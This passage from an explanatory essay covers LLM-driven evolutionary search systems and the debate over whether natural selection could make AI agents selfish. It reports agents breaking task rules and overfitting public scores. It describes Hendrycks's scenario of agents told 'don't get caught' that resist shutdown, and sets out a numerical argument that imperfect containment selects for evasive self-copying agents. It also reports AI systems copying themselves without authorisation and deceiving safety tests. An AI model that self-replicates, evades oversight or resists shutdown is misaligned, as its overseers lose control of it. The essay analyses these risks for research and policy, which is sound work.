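Others soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses another to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming certain patterns. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve itself to software that computes on encrypted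 data.

### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve improves a program but doesn't change the system that writes the improvements. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test the changes instead.

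The population consists of coding agents. Each agent is a Python program that calls a language model and lets it use tools to read, write and run code. The language model never changes, but the agent can edit its own Python code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The editing tool could only replace whole files.

In each round, a second language model examines the records of a parent agent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent then makes this change in a copy of its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. An agent with score α (the fraction of tasks it solves) and n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

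w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor favours agents that solve more tasks, and the second favours agents with fewer children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets w = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. Like MAP-Elites, this formula offers a way around deceptive scores. The best agent's lineage included two steps at which the score fell.

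Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On the whole of Polyglot the rise was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The evolved agents could edit single lines, and they made several attempts at a problem and compared them. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

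| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters, since there was almost no progress without it. Self-improvement matters less than the method's name suggests. When the original, unimproved agent wrote all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full method. The full run also cost about $22,000, while the two lower-scoring versions cost about $10,000 each, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending.

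The gains did not always carry over to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent and the original agent 19 per cent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored 36.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hardly more than the original's 35.6 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, which is hard to accept for the second.

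SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed. These flaws cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the improvement, because the original and evolved agents used the same model and faced the same tests. A narrower concern is that the first 60 problems used to compare agents came from only two software projects.

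### Stagnation, according to DarwinX

*DarwinX*, a later system from Zhang, Dai and colleagues at the software company Salesforce (2026), starts from the observation that agents that edit themselves tend to stop improving. The paper gives two reasons. One is path dependence, where early edits constrain later ones until a single lineage stops improving. The other is cross-task interference, where an edit that helps with one kind of task makes the agent worse at another, so that gains and losses cancel out.

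DarwinX evolves what engineers call an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around an unchanged language model. To limit interference, it compares each child with its parent task by task. If Δ is the change in the success rate on one task, a child qualifies only if

sum of all Δ > 0, and sum of all losses ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. Suppose each agent tries every task three times. A child that goes from no successes to three on one task, but from three to two on another, has a net gain of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and a loss of 1/3. It qualifies only if δ is at least 1/3. Further tests must then confirm the result before the child can steer the search. To counter path dependence, DarwinX keeps lineages that are good at different tasks and tries to merge their edits.

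On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the harness raised the score from 75.5 to 83.2 per cent with the same model. On WebArena-Infinity, a set of tasks in web applications, it raised the score from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent, where any success by forbidden means counted as a failure. The evolved agent broke the rules in 17 cases, compared with 293 for the original agent.

These results show that a harness can improve a great deal, but they are weak evidence for the two explanations. Zhang, Dai and colleagues use path dependence and interference to motivate their design but measure neither, and they cite earlier work by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues for the plateau. By far the largest gain came in the WebArena-Infinity run, where DarwinX rejected every merge it tried and improved along one short main lineage. Path dependence evidently did not prevent a large gain there.

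On a third benchmark, TerminalWorld, evolution seems to have stopped for a more ordinary reason. The score on the training tasks rose from about 50 to 100 per cent, so further improvements could no longer raise it. On 41 tasks not used during evolution, the final harness solved 28 and the original 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Moving targets and lifelike worlds

If a population has nothing more to gain from a fixed test, one remedy is a test that gets harder as the population improves. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar et al., 2026) tried this. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Its programs play Core War, in which rival programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model evolves a program that can beat the winners of all previous rounds,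 so every round adds an opponent.

Competing with their predecessors over many rounds also made the winners better against human-written programs they had never met during evolution. But winners from independent runs came to behave more alike, even though their code still differed. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. It also looks like the limit Taylor saw in Hillis's evolving sorting programs, because the winners seem to approach one good general way of playing a fixed game.

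*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also uses AI models, in this case to evaluate whole simulated worlds. Its method, ASAL, works with Lenia, the Game of Life and several other kinds of world. A model trained on images and their captions turns each picture of a world into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. ASAL can then search for a world that matches a written description, or for a collection of worlds that differ as much as possible.

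ASAL can also search for worlds that keep changing. For each moment in a run, it uses the image model to find the most similar earlier moment. It gives higher scores to worlds where even this closest match is poor, so worlds that freeze or repeat themselves score badly. With this score, ASAL found cellular automata that stay active in a way that resembles the Game of Life. Its other searches found unfamiliar creatures in Lenia.

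ASAL makes it much quicker to search through possible worlds, which researchers used to do by eye. But its score has the same weakness as other measures of novelty, because it covers a limited stretch of time and counts only the differences that the image model detects. A new way of surviving that looks like an old one would not raise the score. The score also doesn't require anything in the world to reproduce, so a world can score high without any evolution.

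### Do these systems overcome the stall?

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside such searches most closely, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They collected 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, using five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and they kept every program, so they could trace lineages and repeat individual steps.

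Runs usually improved in a few large jumps and then stopped improving. The typical run found its best program about halfway through on the programming tasks and about three quarters of the way through on the mathematical tasks. Lineages were also short. The best program was typically six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming, whereas the Avida lineage that evolved EQU took 111 steps. A step written by a language model can do far more than a random mutation, but the chains of improvements in these runs were much shorter than the word "evolution" suggests.

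The models also reintroduced deleted code. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. This share grew during the run in 118 of the 121 cases.

Much of the late progress came from tuning numbers in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they could compare, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On one geometry problem, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while 100 rounds of evolution had reached 0.521. Edits that changed a program's structure were more likely than the average edit to raise the score, but the models made them less often than they adjusted numbers.

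In another test, the researchers took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a run and gave each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the original. So a breakthrough often depended less on one lucky mutation than on what the model could already do with the information in the prompt.

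Some of the apparent progress in the programming contests was overfitting. The systems received a public score, and the researchers later rescored the results with the private tests. Two of the four systems raised their public score but not their private score on at least 30 per cent of their problems.

A hundred rounds is short, and none of the runs used AlphaEvolve itself. Some Avida populations improved again after a very long plateau, so 50 rounds without improvement are weak evidence of what a longer run would do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving in a longer run. Still, the growing share of recycled code suggests that extra rounds would bring smaller and smaller gains unless something else changed.

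One such change is a better language model. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improve as the underlying model does. Another is letting the search draw on more than the model already knows. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) does this by combining the evolutionary loop with a system that looks up research. In both cases, as in the experiment on simulated eyes, the new possibilities came from outside the evolving population. AlphaEvolve did speed up the training of the models it runs on by 1 per cent, but this saves time without teaching the models anything new.

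Language models have therefore solved one of the old problems, that random changes easily break ordinary code. Evolutionary searches now improve real software and mathematical records. However, they start from code that people wrote and use models trained on far more human-written code, so they do not meet Yampolskiy's demand for a program evolved without human help. The other problem, that evolution in computers stops producing novelty, remains. Nobody has yet shown that any of these systems keeps producing new kinds of solution after the first successes.

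### Is it still artificial selection?

Zhang, Dai and colleagues describe DarwinX as natural selection in the literal sense, because nobody picks the winners by hand and the system never sees the correct solutions. But people wrote the tests that decide which harnesses DarwinX copies, so this is automated artificial selection.

The same is true of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on its use in mathematics, describes a loop that mimics natural selection, but the user typically provides the evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users also specify the measures to improve. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to formulate them.

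Writing a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing what the system did with their first attempt. Karl Sims had the same experience when his creatures fell over instead of walking. Better mutations do not remove this difficulty and may make it worse, because a model that understands the code can find a flaw in the scoring faster than random mutation could.

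The Darwin Gödel Machine is a slightly harder case. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score, which resembles the minimal criterion in Chromaria. An agent that damaged its own ability to edit code would leave no descendants even if nobody measured it. But the benchmark score affects how often each agent reproduces, and agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

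In Digital Red Queen, each program's success depends on its opponents, so part of the selection pressure evolves with them. People still chose the game and the rule that its winners become parents. ASAL uses an image model to judge candidates, but people chose the model and the criteria. So none of these systems works by natural selection.

### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that an AI needs open-endedness to reach general superhuman intelligence. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, proofs or game moves, and tries to predict the next ones.

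Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The series is novel if, whatever t is, there are always later items that are harder to predict, so that

L(t, T′) > L(t, T) for some T′ > T.

It is learnable if seeing more of the series makes a given item easier to predict, so that

L(t′, T) < L(t, T) when t < t′ < T.

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Random noise fails because watching it for longer never makes it easier to predict. A textbook reread many times fails because it soon holds no surprises. A good research field passes because next decade's results would baffle today's students but make sense to anyone who had followed the work in between.

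Hughes and colleagues argue from this definition that a superhuman AI would have to do things beyond what people already know, and that people would have to be able to learn from them, or they could not recognise or use them. A model trained on a fixed collection of human data cannot keep doing this, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the collection. It therefore needs a continuing source of new material, which Hughes and colleagues suggest could come from methods including reinforcement learning, AI systems that set their own tasks, and evolutionary algorithms. They think language models would help greatly, because these models have absorbed much of what people find interesting.

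The weakest step in Hughes and colleagues' argument is from "superhuman" to "open-ended". Most people would call a system superhuman if it could solve any problem people gave it better than any person could, even if it never came up with a problem of its own. Its output might still be novel and learnable without end, but only because people kept asking new questions, so the open-ended system would be the people and the machine together. Hughes and colleagues could accept this and still be right that a single training run on fixed data is not enough, but that is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

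A stall is still hard to recognise under this definition, because the surprises must never end. Whether a program meets it also depends on the observer, since a program that seems endlessly inventive to a beginner may seem repetitive to an expert.

Other critics worry more about the consequences of acting on the argument than about whether it is correct. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues reply in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that a system which keeps producing things its makers did not expect is therefore hard to predict and control. This is difficult to avoid because, by definition, a system is not open-ended for developers who can foresee everything it will do.

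Even if Hughes and colleagues are right, evolution is only one of the routes they propose. Their examples include AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself and found moves that surprised expert players, who then learned from them. It did this by reinforcement learning within the rules of a single game, with no population of competing organisms.

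## Are today's AI systems under natural selection?

AlphaGo had no population, but today's AI models exist in many versions, which people constantly copy, modify and abandon. Most of these versions meet Lewontin's three conditions in a minimal sense. In nearly every case, though, people still decide which versions to copy, so the selection is artificial. The dispute is about how long people will keep making that choice, and whether competition among them could favour the same traits as natural selection.

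### Four cases

Gradient descent, the method used to train almost all current AI models, works on a single model. It measures the error in the model's output, calculates how changing each numerical weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Each version of the model replaces the one before it, so there are no competing models that leave different numbers of copies. The process is more like an animal learning than a species evolving. A model that rewrote itself would not be under natural selection either, because recursive self-improvement is not replication, as *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* points out.

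Selection occurs when a company trains several candidates and keeps the best, or builds a new model from what it learned with an old one. Successive commercial releases differ, and each keeps much of its predecessor's design and training methods. But as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. The company decided what to keep, with its customers in mind.

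Heredity is easier to see in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can fine-tune such a model (train it further on their own data) and publish the result. They also exchange adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) and merge several models into one. A popular version becomes the starting point for others, and no single organisation controls which versions spread.

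Prompts and agent templates are even easier to copy. A template contains the instructions and tools that turn a language model into an agent for a particular kind of work. People copy a template that seems to work, change a few lines and pass it on.

| Case | What varies | What later versions inherit | Who decides what to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on one model | Successive states of the same weights | Most of each weight's value | Nobody, since there are no competing copies |
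| Commercial releases | Designs, data, training methods | Much of the design, often including ideas from competitors | The company, under pressure from customers and regulators |
| Fine-tuned open-weight models | Weights, adapters, merges | The parent's weights with some changes | Many independent users |
| Prompts and agent templates | Wording, tools, stored memories | The text with some edits | Many independent users |
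| Agents that copy themselves without supervision (hypothetical) | Anything that changes between copies | Whatever the agent copies | Nobody |

Fine-tuned models and templates come closest to natural selection. Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Someone who copies a popular template may not know which of its sentences makes it work, so traits that nobody chose can spread. Such traits also spread in domesticated animals and plants. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, counts the unintended effects of human propagation as part of domestication.

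### Hendrycks's argument

The argument that selection will turn AI against human interests comes mainly from Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive.

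He illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. Companies give their agents goals and constraints, and some replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The less constrained agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law would help. Competing companies copy it. Meanwhile, companies check their agents less and less, because checking is slow and they haven't needed to correct one in months. The agents gain access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and the ones that make themselves hard to switch off stay in use.

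A small advantage is enough. Suppose one agent in a hundred has the weaker constraint and earns 2 per cent more, and companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of less constrained agents to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.02 in each round of copying. They make up half of the population after

log 99 / log 1.02 ≈ 232 rounds.

That would take humans thousands of years, but Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, perhaps with many passing in a few minutes. He also infers that some developers building altruistic AI is not enough if others build agents that outcompete it.

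"Selfish" has a technical meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs counts as selfish, even if it wants nothing, because people then have less control over AIs' inner workings. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it also covers much behaviour that developers want and would not ordinarily call selfish.

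Natural selection can favour cooperation under some conditions, such as between relatives or between individuals who deal with each other repeatedly and return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will protect humans from AIs that surpass them. He does not treat harm to humans as inevitable, and proposes to counter it by designing the AIs' motivations, constraining their actions, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

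### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that little follows from this, because the conditions are minimal and a population can meet them while evolving very differently from wild animals. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a property that populations can have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Paradigm cases of natural selection lie in one region of this space, and marginal cases lie outside it. Slime moulds are marginal because they lack a clear divide between generations, and most computer viruses are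 marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

AI development differs from the evolution of animals and plants in several ways. In animals and plants, new variation comes largely from random mutation and from shuffling existing genes. Copying errors are rare in software, so most new variation has to come from engineers or AI systems, and it may be a complete redesign instead of a small change. Traits also pass between lineages when companies borrow from each other. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as family trees become tangled in this way.

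This last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because tangled ancestry can make a population less typical without making selection weak. Bacteria borrow genes from unrelated lineages, as Boudry and Friederich themselves mention, and this helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics.

Their argument depends most on another dimension, the extent to which intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct variation, selection or both, and Boudry and Friederich consider directing selection more important. If breeders choose which organisms reproduce, the population evolves in the direction they want even when mutations are purely random.

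Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of selection without a breeder. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that evolution occurs in both cases, but argue that the kind of selection greatly affects which traits evolve.

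### Dogs, airlines and deception

Their example is the dog. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and have often killed dogs that attacked people or stopped those dogs from reproducing. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, but it produces the opposite of selfishness. Domestication depends on whether people control reproduction, which is why biologists often regard house cats as only partly domesticated. By that standard, current AI systems are domesticated, but they are not necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal machines.

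Hendrycks could reply that companies are not free to breed what they like, because those that put safety first lose out to competitors. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made flying safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set standards, and courts award damages. Costly settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which had revealed serious security failures, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. In the numerical example, if companies find and withdraw 3 per cent of the less constrained agents in each round, their growth factor falls from 1.02 to 1.02 × 0.97 = 0.99, and these agents slowly disappear.

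The direction of selection therefore depends on whether the penalty for getting caught outweighs the gain from misconduct. The harm done by an AI agent may be much harder to notice or trace than a plane crash, particularly if the agent is good at avoiding detection. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two related differences between AI and aviation. AI has far more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and engineers do not fully understand how AI systems work. They respond that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

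Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people select it and pretends to be docile. They find this close to circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves, since an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. For a Darwinian explanation to work, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect that, though they do not rule out catastrophic deception that arises in some other way.

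They do agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could make them as dangerous as he fears. Even then, they add, very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to selection.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a warning in the journal *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The two scenarios closely match domesticated and feral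 AI, respectively.

Plenty of current work fits the breeder scenario. Researchers have used repeated variation and selection to improve prompts, to find prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and to evolve learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists these examples from the paper and reports the paper's assessment that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

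For the ecosystem scenario, Müller and his co-authors rely on digital evolution, including the parasites and cheats that arose in Tierra. In experiments with Avida, competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions. Müller and his co-authors conclude that we should expect selfish behaviour by default when things multiply, vary and inherit in an ecosystem. The experiments support this well for programs that already copy themselves and compete for space. They cannot show that current AI is about to start doing so, because Ray and the Avida team gave their first organisms the ability to copy themselves.

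High intelligence is not necessary either. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller and his co-authors therefore consider the ability to evolve greater complexity a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. Evolvable AI might also change faster than any virus, since a system could pass on what it had learned and search for useful code instead of relying on random mutations.

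Müller and his co-authors reject the comparison with dogs because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which they think could close the gap that lets people stay in control. Breeding cows for more milk, for example, does not help them escape from the farmer.

### Why imperfect containment selects for evasion

Unless an attempt to stop a population from reproducing is perfect, it will select most strongly for whatever lets members escape it. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release for the *PNAS* paper, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics and pests evolving resistance to pesticides.

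The more effectively a clean-up removes ordinary copies of a self-copying agent, the more it increases the share of copies that can evade it. Suppose a million copies are running, and 100 of them have a heritable change that makes them harder to detect. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, leaving 9,999 ordinary copies and 50 evasive ones. The evasive share has risen from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. If both kinds multiply equally fast until there are a million again after each round, a second clean-up raises the share to 20 per cent and a third to 93 per cent. If each clean-up removed only 60 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the evasive ones, the share would reach only 0.02 per cent after three rounds.

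Strong containment may still be better than weak containment. A thorough clean-up leaves fewer copies in which a new form of evasion could arise, and if it removes them all before one does, selection has nothing left to act on. People eradicated smallpox this way. The argument that containment selects for evasion also assumes that the agents copy themselves and pass on their differences, which is the point in dispute.

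Charles Ofria's Avida organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during his test, which shows that evasion can evolve without intelligence or a wish to deceive. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity, because the organisms had no prior selfish aim. But they gained from evading the test only because they copied themselves outside it. A model that is copied only when its developer decides to copy it cannot gain in this way, although selection can still favour models that merely look good in tests.

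### Many breeders, or an ecology?

Boudry answered at length in an essay and published a condensed version in *PNAS* in July 2026. He first objects to the claim that current methods are approaching an ecosystem. The paper he is answering gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as one example, but Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose its benchmarks.

The disagreement is sharper over open-weight models and agent templates. Müller and his co-authors argue that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." They add that selection happens at several stages, so later stages can bring back traits that the first stage removed. For example, a company may select for docility, but then platforms select for engagement and criminals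 select for the ability to attack.

Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds this way, often unconsciously. He thinks varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as dogs diverged into very different breeds. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from human intentions, like the harm from cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

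His reply works only if the breeders want different things. If almost all of them also prefer agents that finish more work with less supervision, their other preferences may cancel out while this shared one pushes every lineage the same way. Whether to call the result breeding or ecology is then mostly a matter of words, though the two differ in what could stop them. A dangerous trait that spreads because people copy it will stop spreading when they stop copying it, but a trait that helps a self-copying agent escape can keep spreading after everybody wants it gone. Fine-tuned models and templates still depend on people to copy them, but stopping thousands of independent users is much harder than persuading one company.

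Boudry also denies that selecting for ability makes AI harder to control, noting that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming less controllable. The example shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming more independent. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas developers want agents to use tools and work unsupervised. The relevant comparison would be a system whose skills include those needed to escape human control.

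### Computer viruses as a precedent

Even Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts that imperfect containment would then select for evasion, making them very hard to eradicate. But he expects an arms race without a final winner, as with computer viruses. A new virus has an advantage at first, and some viruses change their own code to avoid recognition, but defenders catch up long before the virus reaches every computer. This has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

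Müller and his co-authors prefer antibiotic resistance as a precedent, because the bacteria themselves evolve to overcome each defence. Most computer viruses, by contrast, do not mutate, as Boudry acknowledges in an earlier paper with Friederich. They improve mainly because people write new ones. Decades of computer viruses therefore provide good evidence about contests between human attackers and defenders, but little about a replicator that finds its own improvements.

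Boudry mentions that human hunters drove large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, an exception to his rule about hosts and prey. He considers it a poor parallel because feral AIs would face other capable AIs rather than large, dumb animals. His optimism therefore depends on the defenders' AIs remaining loyal and being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

### The authors' reply

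Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible.

They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. The more complex a system becomes, the more its developers have to judge it by its behaviour, or "phenotype", and such tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent trials will miss the failure about 90 per cent of the time. A system that can deceive people may also use deception to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation.

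In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that precaution also harms people. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for the suspension of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He concedes that breeders run some risk when they can see only the phenotype, but says that all breeders were in that position until recently. He also argues that a language model imitates the deception in its training text but gains nothing from it, because its propagation does not depend on deceiving anyone.

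That is right about a single conversation but may not hold across successive versions of a model. A company is more likely to keep building on a model that passes its safety tests, so a flaw that the tests miss can persist into the next version. Boudry argues more convincingly that companies select against deceptive behaviour by retraining models when they discover it. This helps only with the behaviour they discover, and neither side offers evidence on how much of it they do.

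The April paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved for a very long time in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. The authors replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which such a virus could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree more about how soon such a ban will matter than about what to ban.

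### From copying to evolving

The best evidence that natural selection may soon matter for AI comes from tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves. RepliBench, for example, tests abilities such as acquiring resources and deploying new copies. The April paper still reported that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. By July, one preprint had described AI systems copying themselves without an explicit instruction, and another had described them doing so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers.

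The statements are compatible if full self-replication includes continuing to run afterwards. The April paper lists self-maintenance as an unresolved threshold because people still provide it. A copy needs a powerful enough computer and someone to pay for the electricity, and the computer's owner may notice it. Müller and colleagues write that the copying observed so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but they think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

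Evolution requires varying descendants that reproduce at different rates, so a population of identical copies can grow but cannot adapt. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems are not by themselves evolution, because breaking into a computer does not create such descendants.

### Measurable thresholds

It would help to know in advance which systems are close to meeting all the conditions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators cannot apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody translates it into things they can measure. They propose to check every agent system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

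- it can replicate or start new instances on its own
- its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later versions
- it has a source of variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- something selects among the variants, for instance benchmarks, engagement, sales or the evasion of controls
- it can act on its environment, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

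The checklist covers the whole system because testing the language model alone can miss changes. In a system called Continual Harness, for example, an agent can change its prompt and memory during a run while the model's weights stay the same. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records showing which prompts, adapters and merges each version came from. Investigators could use these records to trace a harmful trait through successive versions, much as Lenski and colleagues traced EQU in Avida.

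The proposed thresholds are mostly prohibitions and safeguards, including no unsupervised self-deployment, no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, and shutdown tests defined in advance. These are easier to enforce than a general warning. But the proposal doesn't specify how much variation or persistence is too much, or how to combine the five properties into a decision. None of the properties directly covers who controls selection. Heredity, variation and selection could all be present both in a sandboxed evolutionary coding system that people control and in a popular agent template that nobody controls.

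### A joint human and AI individual

Most of this debate treats humans and AI as separate populations. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey warned in a 2023 viewpoint that AIs that copy themselves with variation could spread rapidly beyond human control. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he also argues that a person and an AI device could become a single reproducing unit. Some major evolutionary transitions joined unlike partners in this way, as when two kinds of ancient microbe formed the ancestor of all cells with a nucleus.

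This would require interactions between person and device that affect how many children people have, and a way for those interactions to pass to the children. Rainey suggests that parents could copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. Selection could then act on person and device as a pair, because families with more successful pairings would leave more descendants who inherited both. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise argues that growing dependence between humans and AI could lead to selection on the two together.

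Copying a parent's assistant for a child would be technically easy, but this kind of evolution would take human generations, and AI products change within months. It would also require the child to keep the inherited assistant, or at least its contents, instead of switching to a newer one from another company.

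## What does selection do to AI agents in experiments and in theory?

Both sides in the dispute over deployed AI relied mostly on the examples of dogs, airlines, bacteria and computer viruses. Other researchers have studied how selection affects AI more directly, using small populations of language-model agents and mathematical models of AI systems that design their own successors. An equation from population biology helps with both approaches because it separates the effect of selection from every other cause of change.

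### The Price equation

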